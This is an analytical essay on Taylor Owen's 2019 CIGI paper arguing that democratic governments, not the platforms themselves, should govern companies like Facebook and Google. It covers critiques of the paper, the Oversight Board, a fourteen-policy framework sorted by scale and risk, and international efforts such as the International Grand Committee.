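# Taylor Owen's "The Case for Platform Governance" and the Field of Platform Governance

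## Why Owen argues that platforms cannot be left to regulate themselves

*The Case for Platform Governance* is a policy paper by Taylor Owen, who holds a chair in media, ethics and communications at McGill University in Montreal. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, published it in November 2019, when Owen was a senior fellow there. The paper discusses how democratic governments should deal with the companies behind services such as Facebook, YouTube and Amazon. Owen proposes a "platform governance agenda", a coordinated set of policies on content, data and competition that each country makes at home and aligns with those of other countries.

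A platform here is a company-run online service that connects large groups of users and sets the rules for what they do there. When Owen wrote, most platforms regulated themselves, meaning that the companies wrote and enforced their own rules without being legally required to. In the introduction to CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), an essay collection published the month before the paper, Owen describes two decades of optimism in which governments believed social media was good for democracy and left the companies alone. Opinion changed with the 2016 US presidential election, when the Russian government used digital platforms to manipulate American voters. Owen treats the election as the trigger, but he traces the cause to the earlier policy of leaving public debate to privately owned services. He writes that platforms resemble shopping malls more than town squares, since they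 are open to the public but run by their owners for profit.

### Governance by platforms and governance of platforms

Robert Gorwa's *What is Platform Governance?* (2019) distinguishes two meanings of "platform governance." Governance by platforms covers the ways a company steers its users, including terms of service, content policies, ranking algorithms and even a sign-up page that offers only two genders. Governance of platforms covers the pressures on the company itself, from legislation and regulators to advocacy groups, investors and employees. Gorwa, a political scientist then at Oxford, wants scholars to study the two together because the laws a company faces shape the rules it writes for users. Owen mainly means governance of platforms, specifically by elected governments.

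Owen calls the companies "largely unregulated", but Gorwa gives a more careful account. Platforms already take content down when governments give legal notice, and privacy and competition authorities can investigate them. Self-regulation also rests on legislation, since the US Communications Decency Act and the EU's E-Commerce Directive limit a platform's legal responsibility for what users post as long as the platform responds adequately to complaints. On Gorwa's account, governments chose this hands-off arrangement, and Owen is in effect asking them to reconsider it.

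### From the 2018 report to the 2019 paper

Owen first developed the argument with Edward Greenspon, president of the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, after a workshop in April 2018. Their report *Democracy Divided* (2018) treated online disinformation and hate as what economists call a negative externality, a cost that a business imposes on people outside its transactions. It traced the problem to bad actors, such as the Russian intelligence services, and to the platforms' business model. Platforms use behavioural tricks to hold an audience so that they can show it more paid messages, and they had until then sold access to finely targeted audiences to anyone who paid, whether to advertise toothpaste or to recruit for a hate group.

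Greenspon and Owen argued that even if the companies' promises to limit the harm were now sincere, self-regulation was no more likely to succeed for platforms than in financial markets, because the economic incentives work against it. They said the companies had been making such promises for nearly a decade. They were answering people who thought the threats exaggerated, trusted the companies to fix them, or feared that government would damage innovation and free speech.

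The report compares platforms with banks at some length, and Owen repeated the comparison briefly in remarks prepared for legislators in May 2019. Before the 2008 crisis, banks traded very profitable derivatives that few people understood, and regulators did not intervene. Each firm pursued its own gain, and the losses spread to people who had never bought a derivative. Governments then put new requirements on the institutions to limit risk to the whole system, without regulating individual trades. Greenspon and Owen wanted the same approach for platforms, with rules that apply to the system and do not require officials to decide what is true.

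The analogy explains well why companies' own caution may fail to protect the public, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. A regulator can require a bank to hold capital and then measure it, but nobody has a comparable measure for the health of public debate. Greenspon and Owen also went beyond system-level regulation by proposing that platforms be liable for content as newspapers are, which would require courts to judge individual posts.

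Owen's position had hardened by 27 May 2019, when he spoke in Ottawa to the International Grand Committee, an ad hoc group of legislators from several countries. In 2018 he and Greenspon had blamed both bad actors and incentives, but in his prepared text, *Remarks by Taylor Owen* (2019), he wrote that the problem "is not one of bad actors but one of structure". He and Greenspon had also called self-regulation insufficient "on its own", while allowing that it might work with a "public interest hammer" behind it. In the prepared text Owen rejected self-regulation and most forms of co-regulation, in which companies and public authorities share the writing or enforcement of rules. He was slightly milder when he spoke, rejecting "many of the forms of co-regulation that are being discussed", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

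Neither version contains the separate argument against co-regulation that it needs. A company's incentives to resist reform are a reason not to let it regulate itself, but a much weaker reason to reject a scheme in which a public authority can punish failure.

By November, Owen had added a second argument, about democratic accountability. In the paper's abstract, he grants that digital technology has been "tremendously empowering", but calls for a system of governance that would both limit its harm to society and hold the "new institutions of power" democratically accountable. A company could reduce the harm it does and still not be accountable to the public.

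### The argument in steps

The reasoning of the testimony, together with the account of the business model in *Democracy Divided*, comes to this:

1. The big social platforms earn their money by holding users' attention, gathering data about them and selling advertisers access to both.
2. The companies are publicly traded, and their shareholders and directors expect growth from that model.
3. The designs that serve growth also produce the harms. Disinformation, hate speech, election interference, privacy breaches, mental health problems and anti-competitive behaviour are therefore symptoms.
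4. A company that went after the cause would be cutting into its own growth, so companies will not reform themselves far enough.
5. The public bears the cost, and elected governments answer to the public. If they find that the structure does harm, it is their responsibility to govern it.

Owen put the last step to the legislators as a conditional, adding aloud that in his view the condition held.

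Owen argued that harms follow from the design of platforms, and he named five features. The attention economy rewards posts that spread and provoke a response over posts that are reliable. "Surveillance capitalism", the business of using personal data to predict and influence behaviour, rewards companies for accumulating that data. Group messaging lets harmful speech, even incitement to violence, spread where outsiders cannot see it. Building for global scale pushes companies towards imperfect automated filtering, moderation and fact-checking. And the design of an unregulated digital economy has let a few companies monopolise the public sphere.

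The incentive argument fits some of these better than others. It is strongest for attention and data, where the harmful feature also brings in revenue. Closed messaging is a harder case, because the feature that hides incitement also protects the privacy of everyone else in the group, and a company might keep it for that reason. Monopoly is a condition of the market more than a feature of any product. Gene Kimmelman, a former competition official at the US Justice Department, explains in the CIGI collection that it arises because users go where other users already are, costs per user fall with size, and more data makes advertising more profitable. One company can come to dominate this way without anyone behaving badly, which supports Owen's emphasis on structure.

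In his introduction to the collection, Owen divides the damage into social, economic and democratic harms. The social harms are a more toxic public sphere, the amplification of false information, polarisation, and the effects on mental health of technology designed around addictive models. The economic harms come from monopoly. Barriers keep new firms out, and a handful of companies have great control over data, advertising and the selection of information. The harms to democracy are a shortage of the reliable information that citizens need, weaker public institutions, and threats to elections themselves. Owen asserts most of this without evidence. He cites a book by the legal scholar Tim Wu on monopoly but no studies on polarisation or mental health, so the introduction doesn't show that platforms cause either of those harms.

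Owen also gives self-regulation less credit than it had earned by 2019. Gorwa lists its advantages: companies can change a policy long before a law could take effect, they know things about their own systems that outsiders do not, and private control of decisions about speech keeps those decisions away from governments that would like to censor. After US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act, a bill on disclosure in online political advertising, Facebook adopted many of its provisions before any vote. But to Gorwa, such reforms seemed designed to head off regulation while preserving a very profitable status quo. They also depended on the companies' goodwill, gave users little recourse, and left the business model unchanged.

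The case of Infowars, the site of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, was similar. Greenspon and Owen recount that in July 2018 a senior Facebook executive defended its presence on the platform as one point of view among many. After a backlash, the company found that Infowars had broken its standards. Such episodes support a moderate version of Owen's claim, that companies act under pressure and seldom do more than it requires. They do not show that government does better. In a note to the same article, Gorwa reports that the US Federal Trade Commission's 2011 and 2012 orders against Google and Facebook over deceptive privacy practices had, by most accounts, largely failed.

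### Harms that also hurt the companies

Owen's argument depends most on its third and fourth steps, where companies keep harmful designs because they are profitable. Paul Gowder of Northwestern University disputes this for some of the harms. Gowder (2023), in *The Enterprise of Platform Governance Development*, agrees that some cases are pure conflicts of interest, such as collecting personal data to target advertising. This may be bad for society, but it is exactly what the advertiser is buying, so the law can only coerce. In his view, fraud, fake ratings, counterfeit goods and viral disinformation are different because they also hurt the platforms. A shopper who receives a counterfeit medical mask from Amazon trusts Amazon less, and a social network full of falsehoods loses its value as a source of information. The introduction to the same book, *The Perils of Platform Misgovernance*, gives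 the example of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which followed years of misinformation on social media. Gowder finds it hard to believe that the companies intended that result.

Why don't platforms stop it, when on paper they have powers any police force would want? They can look up almost anything a user has done by querying a database, and they can punish users with a click.

Gowder gives two explanations. The first is that companies can see what users post without understanding it. Lawyers and engineers in Menlo Park, California, may be unable to tell whether a post from Kenya is a joke or a threat, and they face that problem across a vast range of cultures. The second is that people within a company want different things. A team whose bonus depends on growth will build features that increase all activity, good and bad. Staff who deal with governments may give way to politicians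 who benefit from disinformation, and the stock market may reward executives for raising this quarter's figures even when that hurts later ones.

Gowder compares such a company to a weak state that cannot control pirates operating from its coast. Other countries suffer from the piracy but cannot easily police the coast themselves, so they help the state build the capacity to do it. Gowder argues that governments should do the same with platforms, using forceful measures. These include changes to corporate law like those the United States made after the Enron accounting scandal, and giving outsiders seats on company boards or a veto over some decisions.

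Gowder's argument does not support self-regulation either. Like Owen, he expects governments to step in, and both discuss pressure from the stock market. But they diagnose the problem differently, which affects the choice of remedy. If Owen is right about disinformation, a large enough fine should work because it makes the harmful design unprofitable. If Gowder is right, a fined company may still be unable to tell which Kenyan posts to remove, or may remove far too many as a precaution. Owen comes close to this point when he says that global scale has driven companies to imperfect automation, but he treats this as a consequence of design and says little about what a willing company would need in order to do better. Gowder's argument does not weaken Owen's case on data collection and targeted advertising.

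### Councils and the Oversight Board

Even people who accept that companies will not police themselves may doubt that governments should take over, especially on matters of speech. Some executives were uneasy about their own power. In August 2019, after a gunman killed 22 people in El Paso, Texas, the network company Cloudflare withdrew its services from 8chan, the forum that had carried a manifesto linked to the attack. As Joan Donovan recounts in the CIGI collection, Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that success in business "does not give us the political legitimacy" to judge content. Two other contributors to the collection look for that legitimacy in bodies independent of both companies and governments.

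Pierre François Docquir, who ran the media freedom programme at the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, presents its proposal for a social media council. Platforms would join voluntarily and promise to carry out the council's decisions in good faith. Council members would come from several sectors of society and judge content moderation (decisions to remove, demote, label or leave up what users post) against international human rights standards. ARTICLE 19 had not decided whether a council should rule on individual complaints or only give general advice. It imagined national councils whose members know the local language and politics, with a global council to keep their principles consistent.

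Docquir thinks that company rules alone give users too little transparency and almost no remedy. But he is equally worried by Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which in his view makes private firms apply criminal law under short deadlines and the threat of heavy fines, so that they remove lawful posts in haste. This is a problem for anyone who concludes that governments must regulate platforms simply because companies will not regulate themselves. Owen partly concedes this, since he told the legislators in Ottawa that the problem of harmful speech had no easy solution.

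As Owen would predict, though, the council is a weak substitute for law. It creates no legal obligation, so a platform that dislikes a ruling can ignore it and suffer only damage to its reputation. Docquir himself lists avoiding harsh legislation among the attractions for companies, which suggests that they would join because a law was coming. A council that reviews moderation would also leave the sale of targeted advertising unchanged. More promisingly, Docquir suggests that a council could stand between a state regulator and the companies as part of a co-regulatory system, and Owen's remarks on incentives give no reason to reject that.

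Meanwhile, in September 2019, Facebook announced a body of its own, the Oversight Board, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had earlier likened to a supreme court. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, describes the design in her essay. The Board would have between 11 and 40 members. Facebook would endow an independent trust to pay them and could not take the money back. The members would choose their own cases, and no one could remove a member for how they voted. Their rulings on individual appeals would bind Facebook. They could only make recommendations on general policy, but the company would have to explain publicly why it did or did not follow them.

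Klonick thought these protections were imperfect but stronger than any Facebook had accepted before. She said the Board would begin to earn legitimacy when users saw Facebook act on its decisions in their interest and against the company's own immediate interest. If that happened often, and on matters that cost Facebook substantial money, Owen's fourth step would be in doubt. However, the binding power she describes covers only individual pieces of content, not how Facebook ranks posts, targets advertisements or collects data, which Owen identifies as the cause.

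Others view the Board less favorably. Sean McDonald, also writing in the CIGI collection, lists independent advisory boards among the ways technology companies divide up their operations and shed liability. In *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, a later chapter of the 2023 book, Gowder considers the suspicion that the Board is "pre-emptive self-regulation" that holds back a regulatory framework for platforms as a whole.

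The difference between the Board's binding rulings and its advice became important in January 2025, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying how, or whether, it had studied their effect on human rights. In rulings published the same day, the Board overturned Meta's original decisions to leave up three posts supporting the 2024 anti-immigrant riots in Britain, but it could only make recommendations about the new policies.

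## The framework: fourteen policies sorted by theme, scale and risk

A government that accepts Owen's diagnosis still has to choose which laws to pass. In his introduction to the CIGI collection, Owen counts data privacy, competition, hate speech, digital literacy, media policy and artificial intelligence among the issues involved. Different ministries handle these issues under different precedents, with little capacity to coordinate. Owen thinks this makes governments slow to act and more likely to fall back on self-regulation. For each policy, he proposes asking which other policies it needs alongside it, at what scale to act, and how much regulatory risk it carries.

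Owen argues that no single-issue policy can solve the problem, because its causes lie in the structure of digital media markets. He wants a "whole-of-government" effort that combines policies on content, data and competition. A privacy law that leaves monopoly alone, for example, would address only part of the problem.

Owen sorts the policies into three scales of action. Some, such as the regulation of speech, should be nationally led, with each country making its own policy and learning from the experiments of others. Others, such as rules on targeted advertising, need international coordination, in which countries align their laws so that their combined markets put pressure on the companies. International collaboration goes further, with countries working jointly so that a rule applies and is enforced in the same way everywhere. Owen's example is standards for AI. He also rates each policy's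 regulatory risk, which is how complex and contested it is to put into practice. The table below sorts the fourteen policies by scale and risk.

| Regulatory risk | Nationally led | International coordination | International collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Civic journalism; digital literacy | Ad transparency; research | Fair taxation |
| Moderate | Limits on mergers and acquisitions | Identification of bots and agents; modernized antitrust | Cyber security against misinformation; data portability and interoperability |
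| High | Content moderation | Liability; data rights | Algorithmic accountability |

Owen's own table lists policies on content first, then data, then competition. Taxation comes last, as a single policy rather than a theme. Owen uses the term to mean updating tax law for digital goods and stopping companies from shifting profits out of the countries where they earn them. He calls the table a typology, says it is neither definitive nor exhaustive, and acknowledges that many of the issues overlap.

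### Ad transparency and liability

Ad transparency rules would show people who is paying to reach them, and perhaps how the advertiser chose them. Flew and Su (2022), in *Mapping International Enquiries into the Power of Digital Platforms*, describe one such proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British advisory body, for labels that make paid election messages easy to identify. The label is a content policy that does little about the data behind the message, and it wouldn't tell voters how a party got their details. Britain's Information Commissioner found in 2018 that political parties were buying marketing lists from data brokers without properly checking that people had consented.

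Limited competition also affects disclosure rules. Kretschmer, Furgal and Schlesinger (2022), in *The Emergence of Platform Regulation in the UK*, report that the British competition authority's 2019 study of digital advertising concentrated on search advertising, dominated by Google, and display advertising, dominated by Facebook. With so few sellers, regulators can easily target a disclosure rule, but each company can also resist a small country. Owen calls for international coordination for this reason. Countries can keep their own election laws and still ask the companies for similar information.

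Owen doesn't explain the low risk rating, but it is easy to defend for disclosure. An official who enforces disclosure doesn't have to decide whether an advertisement is true, and Facebook had already adopted many provisions of the Honest Ads Act voluntarily. The main difficulty is deciding which advertisements count as political. However, Owen also says that governments could in some cases suspend the market for finely targeted advertising, and he lists this among the steps with limited risk too. The low rating suits a suspension much less well, because it would take away revenue that Owen himself says companies will fight to keep.

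Liability, a platform's legal responsibility for what its users post or for harm its service causes, is a much harder case. Owen again calls for international coordination but rates the risk high. Governments can choose from several designs. American law gives platforms broad protection. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive, a platform can lose its protection once it has actual knowledge of illegal content, and Kretschmer and colleagues note that a detailed notice from a British police unit can give it that knowledge. In 2019 a House of Commons committee proposed a new category of company, neither platform nor publisher, that would become liable for harmful posts after someone had identified them.

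All of these designs affect moderation, and a strict one can lead platforms to remove content hastily, as Docquir feared Germany's law would. Flew and Su give the example of Australia, whose parliament quickly passed a law against sharing "abhorrent violent material" after an Australian gunman streamed his 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Critics objected that the law's vague wording could encourage companies to block too much.

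The scale Owen assigns to liability is also in tension with his view that speech regulation must be national. He places content moderation at the national level, but liability for users' posts is one of the main ways a state regulates speech. The two entries are compatible only if countries split the task. They could agree on procedure, such as what a valid notice contains and how long a company has to respond, while each decides which speech is illegal. Owen does not spell out this division. Strict laws may also weaken competition, because a large platform can pay for the lawyers and moderators needed to comply and a new rival may not be able to. The EU's proposal for a Digital Services Act addressed this by placing some duties only on very large platforms.

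### What the other entries could contain

Most of the remaining entries are headings that could cover either a mild law or a drastic one. On mergers, the Australian competition regulator wanted large platforms to agree to give notice of planned acquisitions so that it could review them in time, but it would still have to find the harm itself. In 2020, staff of a US House of Representatives subcommittee went much further and suggested that the law presume against a dominant company buying a start-up, which would leave the company to justify the purchase. A single rating of "moderate" hardly seems to fit both proposals.

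Gene Kimmelman's essay in the collection, "Syncing Antitrust and Regulatory Policies to Boost Competition in the Digital Market", calls in its title for coordinating antitrust and regulation. Antitrust law deals with particular mergers and abuses, while regulation sets standing rules for a market. Kimmelman's explanation of monopoly gives a reason to use both. If people join a network because their friends are on it, they still have that reason to join after the company is punished for one abuse. A rule on interoperability, which lets users of one service communicate with users of another, would weaken that reason. A government following Kimmelman would have to manage interoperability and antitrust as one project, although Owen lists them separately and at different scales.

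For data rights, Sean McDonald's essay "The Fiduciary Supply Chain" uses the idea of a fiduciary, someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, such as a trustee. This duty is hard to apply online because, as McDonald complains, technology companies divide up their operations and shed liability. If the duty binds only the company that first collects the data, it gives little protection once that company has passed the data to a contractor. An effective duty would have to follow the data, often across borders, which helps explain why Owen rates data rights as high in risk.

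Victor Pickard's "Public Investments for Global News" concerns public money for journalism. Owen calls civic media a public good, makes support for it nationally led, and rates the risk low. Pickard's title suggests a larger scale than the national one Owen assigns. The source of the money matters more than the scale, though, because the same policy can be low-risk or highly contested depending on who pays. Subsidies and tax relief for charitable donations, both among the recommendations that Flew and Su collected, need only a government willing to fund them. But when Australia proposed a code under which platforms would bargain with publishers over payment, Facebook removed Australian news from its users' feeds in February 2021 to press the government to drop it.

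### What a government would do first

Taken at face value, the ratings suggest an order in which a government could act. It could start with journalism and digital literacy, which are low in risk and need no other country's agreement, then work with partners on ad transparency and research. Taxation is also low in risk but requires joint action, so it would take longer. Antitrust, mergers and portability would follow. Owen says that moderation, liability and AI governance will need substantial new policy ideas before anyone can legislate well.

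This order is practical, but it fits badly with Owen's diagnosis. He blames the harms on business models that reward attention and collecting data. Data rights and algorithmic accountability address those models most directly, and he rates both as high-risk. A government that adopted only the easy policies would teach people to recognise misinformation and pay reporters to correct it, while the companies kept profiting from its spread. Owen insists on combining policies to prevent this, but he does not say how a government should combine them when some are ready years before others.

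The risk ratings also conflict with the surrounding text. Just before the table, Owen says that some policies have "a high degree of consensus and limited risk in implementation". These include stronger data privacy rights and a competition policy that would undo past acquisitions and separate the ownership of a platform from the development of products on it. But in the table, he rates data rights as high risk and antitrust and mergers as moderate risk. "Data rights" may cover more than privacy, such as ownership of data, but Owen doesn't draw that distinction. The conflict matters in practice because privacy law would be among a government's first tasks according to the text but among its last according to the table.

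Owen does not say whether he based the risk scores on expert opinion, a comparison of existing laws or his own judgment, and he gives no criteria that someone else could use to check them. The single score also combines different kinds of risk. A law may be technically difficult, threaten free speech or face opposition from powerful companies. Liability is risky mainly because it could harm free speech, and taxation mainly because countries may fail to agree. A minister would prepare for those two problems very differently.

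Owen's treatment of politics makes this worse. He writes that governments have enacted few of the low-risk measures because of a lack of "political will, not policy or technical complexity". But if there were really a high degree of consensus, this lack of will would need explaining. Flew and Su partly explain it by noting that the largest technology companies are among the biggest spenders on lobbying in the United States, and that some have acted against governments elsewhere, as Facebook did in Australia. Such opposition is a risk of regulating, and a rating that leaves it out will make popular measures that companies oppose look easier than they are.

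### Were governments converging?

Owen proposes this agenda, but he also says that many governments "are converging" on it. Two studies of official reports allow a rough test of that claim.

Kretschmer and colleagues studied eight British reports published between September 2018 and February 2020 by government, parliamentary committees, regulators and independent reviewers. They coded the reports by hand for the harms described, the areas of law invoked, the agencies named and the tools proposed. They found more than 80 distinct harms and eight areas of law: data protection, competition, education, media, consumer protection, tax and finance, intellectual property, and security. They also profiled the nine agencies mentioned most, which together employed fewer than 3,000 people.

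Much of this supports Owen. Six of the eight areas have rough counterparts in his table, and the solutions emphasize data and competition law. Coordination was also needed. Three regulators, responsible for communications, competition and data protection, had the legal powers and staff to take on more, and in July 2020 they formed an informal alliance. But consumer protection and intellectual property have no entry in Owen's table, although copyright accounts for most of the content that platforms take down. The reports also described harm quite differently depending on whether their authors worried about children, elections or markets.

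The British reports also reflected a narrow idea of what a platform is. Of their 4,325 references to companies, 3,320 (76 per cent) were to Google, Facebook and their subsidiaries. Officials may have agreed more on the need to do something about two American firms than on how to govern platforms in general.

Flew and Su scanned 65 public inquiries held between 2017 and 2020 and used text-coding software to analyse 20 of them. Seven came from Britain, four from Canada, three from the European Union, and one each from Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, the United States and the United Nations. Ten of the reports were mainly about content, seven about competition and three about rights, including privacy and the use of data. This grouping closely resembles Owen's. Data portability appeared under all three headings, which supports his view that the themes overlap.

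Their conclusion is more cautious than his. Countries had similar reasons for wanting to regulate but "less consensus" about how to do it. Five of the seven competition reports made recommendations on mergers, and only three on data portability or open data. Flew and Su also found that the pressure to regulate was usually national and often followed the electoral cycle. Kretschmer and colleagues go further, suggesting that countries were arguably competing to set the standard, with post-Brexit Britain eager to export its own. The EU, for instance, wanted to use numerical thresholds to decide which companies its new rules would cover, while Britain preferred to leave more to the regulator's discretion.

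Where the reports agreed on a method, they favored co-regulation, which Owen distrusts and much of which he had rejected in Ottawa that May. Six of the ten content reports recommended codes of practice written with companies and civil society, and the British study likewise found a revival of codes that sit between self-regulation and state enforcement.

The two studies are not independent, since Flew and Su modelled theirs on the British one and at least three British documents appear in both. Both examined recommendations, not laws. With those limits, they support a weaker claim than Owen's: by 2020, several wealthy democracies had come to see content, data and competition as connected problems but had not agreed on a common set of remedies.

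### A fourth domain and a wider map

Owen revised the framework in 2021–22 with Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer and researcher, and Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia. Both had written for the 2019 collection. The three kept content, data and competition as domains and added infrastructure as a fourth. Tworek and Owen (2023), in *Platform Governance in Canada*, explain that platforms depend on communications networks, computing, energy and human labour. Joan Donovan's 2019 essay had already described how Cloudflare, a network company, cut off a whole forum, but nothing in Owen's table dealt with infrastructure companies.

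*Platform Governance in Canada* introduces 16 short essays that apply the four domains to one country. Six are on content, three on data, three on competition and four on infrastructure. The infrastructure essays include work on labour rights, geopolitics, the environment, and generative AI's use of material that others have put online. Several of the content and data essays deal with bills that the Canadian government was then promoting, and the government partly funded the project. On competition, Tworek and Owen found only two peer-reviewed articles on Canada's own large platform, the online shop builder Shopify, and these were by researchers in Germany and Pakistan.

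The introduction uses the domains to set bills and research side by side and to show which areas lack knowledge, but it omits the ratings for scale and risk. This makes the framework easier to defend, because nobody has to justify a score, but less useful to a government deciding what to do first. The claim about convergence also became firmer. In 2019 Owen wrote of what "might be called" a platform governance agenda, and in 2023 he and Tworek wrote of what "scholars call" one, though Owen was one of those scholars.

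The same four domains organise Nyabola, Tworek and Owen's book *Global Platform Governance*, which Bloomsbury scheduled for 17 September 2026. The main change is its focus beyond Europe and North America, as the subtitle, *Regulating Big Tech beyond the Trans-Atlantic*, indicates. The 15 chapters after the introduction include studies of Facebook's content moderation in Ethiopia, the market power of the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom, China's crackdown on its technology companies, and Chinese digital infrastructure in Africa. The editors want policymakers to take seriously the different ways countries own and regulate platforms.

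There is good reason for this beyond the editors' word. In *Regulating Digital Media in Africa*, Obia and Bah complain that research on internet regulation centres on Western democracies. They cite a 2022 collection of "global perspectives" on internet governance that contained nothing on African regulation, although governments from Egypt to Zambia had introduced rules. Flew and Su also confined their scan to liberal democracies, so that the cases would be comparable. A framework built from such cases rests on the assumptions that the dominant company is foreign, usually American, and that the government regulating it answers to voters. The first assumption fails for Safaricom, and the second fails for China. A Chinese antitrust case might fit Owen's competition theme without making anyone more accountable to the public, which was half of his purpose.

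It is harder to establish how widely other scholars have adopted the framework. The publisher's advertising calls the book "field-defining", but that is not evidence of influence. Most of the works that clearly use the framework come from Owen and his co-editors. When Kretschmer and colleagues list the works behind the new academic field of platform governance, they name two by Gorwa from 2019 and none by Owen. That is only one list, but other researchers also describe the same shift in different terms. Flew and Su write of a "policy turn", and Obia and Bah of a "regulatory turn".

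Owen's circle helped organise the field. Sonja Solomun, research director of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which Owen leads at McGill, co-organised the first annual conference of the Platform Governance Research Network in March 2021. Her *Toward a Global Platform Governance Research Agenda* (2021), written for CIGI, set out the gaps she thought researchers urgently needed to fill.

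## How countries were meant to act together, and why critics doubt it

Owen's plan for cooperation starts from the size of markets. In his introduction to CIGI's collection, he argues that no state can change the structure of the platform economy by itself, and that countries should combine their weight. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Platforms operate worldwide, and where no country enforces rules of its own, they apply their own terms of service.
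2. A country that regulates alone faces a rich, powerful company and a technically complex problem, so it will struggle to make its rules stick.
3. If several countries adopt similar rules, for instance on targeted advertising, they put a much larger combined market behind the same demand.

Owen leaves the regulation of speech to each country, so this mechanism does not cover it. He wants countries to enforce AI standards jointly, because a country might otherwise leave enforcement to its neighbours or use lax rules to attract companies.

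Owen does not explain how the pressure in the third step reaches a company. A platform might fear losing revenue, since it can afford to abandon one small market but not ten. It might also find it convenient to follow the same rules in several countries, since once it has had to build an archive of political advertisements for one country, it can offer the same archive to the next at little cost.

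Convenience gives companies a reason to comply only if countries' laws match closely, because a company facing ten definitions of a political advertisement has to comply with each one separately. Fear can work when the laws differ more, but only if governments back each other up. For it to have worked when Facebook removed Australian news in 2021, other governments would have had to respond on Australia's behalf, and nothing in Owen's plan obliges them to.

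### The post-war model and the Digital Stability Board

Owen compares the task with the one governments faced after the Second World War, when they wrote new rules for finance, trade and development. He thinks the digital economy needs similar rules for data, competition and content. Owen returned to the comparison in April 2020 in *A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods*, written with Rohinton Medhora, then CIGI's president. Bretton Woods is the New Hampshire resort where the Allies agreed in 1944 to found the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

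Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official who worked at CIGI, proposes a Digital Stability Board in his essay in the 2019 collection. He bases it on a more recent model, the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created during the financial crisis. The financial board brings together officials from 25 jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and standard-setting bodies. It looks for weaknesses in the financial system, develops policies to deal with them, and monitors whether members carry the policies out.

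Fay's digital version would have a similar plenary of officials, with working groups that include regulators, civil society and the platforms. It would develop common principles on privacy, algorithms, competition, elections and social media content, while allowing for national variation. Fay and Medhora (2021), in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, proposed the idea to the G20 in more detail. They wanted the board to review the platforms' compliance, publish an annual report on digital risks, and have access to the companies' data and algorithms. The board could start small, by coordinating technical standards.

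Fay and Medhora stress that the financial board delivered large reforms against powerful opposition without a treaty. They credit its structure and its open, participatory forums. But its members had just been through a crisis, wanted to avoid another, and broadly agreed that banks needed to be safer. Governments agree less on what people should be allowed to say online, which Fay includes in the proposed digital board's remit and Owen would leave to each country. The G20 did not create the digital board.

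### What the grand committee and the regulators' network did

In 2019 Owen thought the International Grand Committee (IGC), a self-selected group of legislators, could become a "catalyzing international institution", and Fay wanted it to launch his board. The IGC achieved less than they had hoped.

The International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy first met in London on 27 November 2018, when legislators from eight countries joined a British parliamentary committee. Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear, and the members left an empty chair for him, as Malaysiakini later reported. They signed a set of principles. According to The IT Law Wiki's entry on the committee, the first was that internet law "must derive from globally agreed principles". Owen testified when the committee met again in Ottawa in May 2019.

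The third meeting took place in Dublin on 7 November 2019. Legislators from Ireland, Australia, Estonia, Finland, Singapore, Britain and the United States signed a declaration of nine principles, which the Irish parliament published in *International Grand Committee meets in Dublin* (2019). They called self-regulation insufficient and asked for full disclosure of who pays for online political advertising and how it is targeted. They also wanted a "dedicated international space" to coordinate internet rules. Unlike the London principle, the Dublin text refers to freedom of speech "in accordance with national laws", which is closer to Owen's division of labour.

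The signatories promised to support or introduce disclosure laws in their own parliaments. The committee also urged individual states to suspend micro-targeted political advertising that contains false information until they regulated it, as The Irish Times reported in *Committee calls for moratorium on targeted social media political ads*.

The group was also unstable. Of the nine countries at the London meeting, only Britain, Ireland and Singapore signed in Dublin, and no Canadian legislator attended. The committee could question executives and embarrass those who stayed away, but its members could not commit their governments to anything, so even if every country had signed, this would not have created the combined market that Owen describes.

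The members planned to meet next in Washington in 2020 and in Brussels in 2020–21. On 29 June 2020, George Washington University held a virtual forum "in cooperation with the members" of the committee, according to the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Forum on Social Media Disinformation and Election Interference*. Speakers included the US congressman Adam Schiff and legislators from Canada, South Africa and the European Parliament. The university did not present the forum as the committee's fourth meeting. A page from Owen's centre, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes the committee in the past tense but still lists the Washington and Brussels meetings as plans.

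After working with politicians, CIGI set up the Global Platform Governance Network for regulators, civil servants and legislative staff. Its partner was Reset, which campaigns for the regulation of technology companies. A research working group tried to coordinate studies and remove barriers to research. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, co-hosted one of its meetings. A transparency working group met during 2021, and its rapporteur explained the resulting report in *Transparency is the best first step towards better digital governance*, published by Brookings.

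CIGI published the report, *Transparency Recommendations for Regulatory Regimes of Digital Platforms*, in March 2022. It advises governments on how to write disclosure rules for social media and other services such as app stores. It also draws on American securities regulation, a form of co-regulation in which an industry body writes and enforces rules for brokers under a public regulator's supervision. Owen had mostly rejected co-regulation in 2019.

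A network of this kind suits the convenience route well, because the people who draft disclosure rules can make them match before they become law. In the report, CIGI suggested that the network "could easily develop into an ongoing institution", so it evidently wasn't one yet. It is unclear whether the network still meets.

### Haggart's trilemma

Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University in Ontario, thinks the difficulty is more basic than weak institutions, which might only need more time and money. In *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem* (2019), he adapts the economist Dani Rodrik's argument about world trade and finance. Haggart claims that a system can fully have any two of democracy, national sovereignty and global platform governance, but never all three.

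If the same platform rules apply everywhere and nation states remain in place, states have to adjust to those rules whatever their voters want, which weakens democracy. Making the global rules democratic would require a common political community that could elect and dismiss the people who write them, and states would give up their sovereignty in this area. If democracy stays within the nation state, voters in different countries will choose different rules, so global governance can't be uniform.

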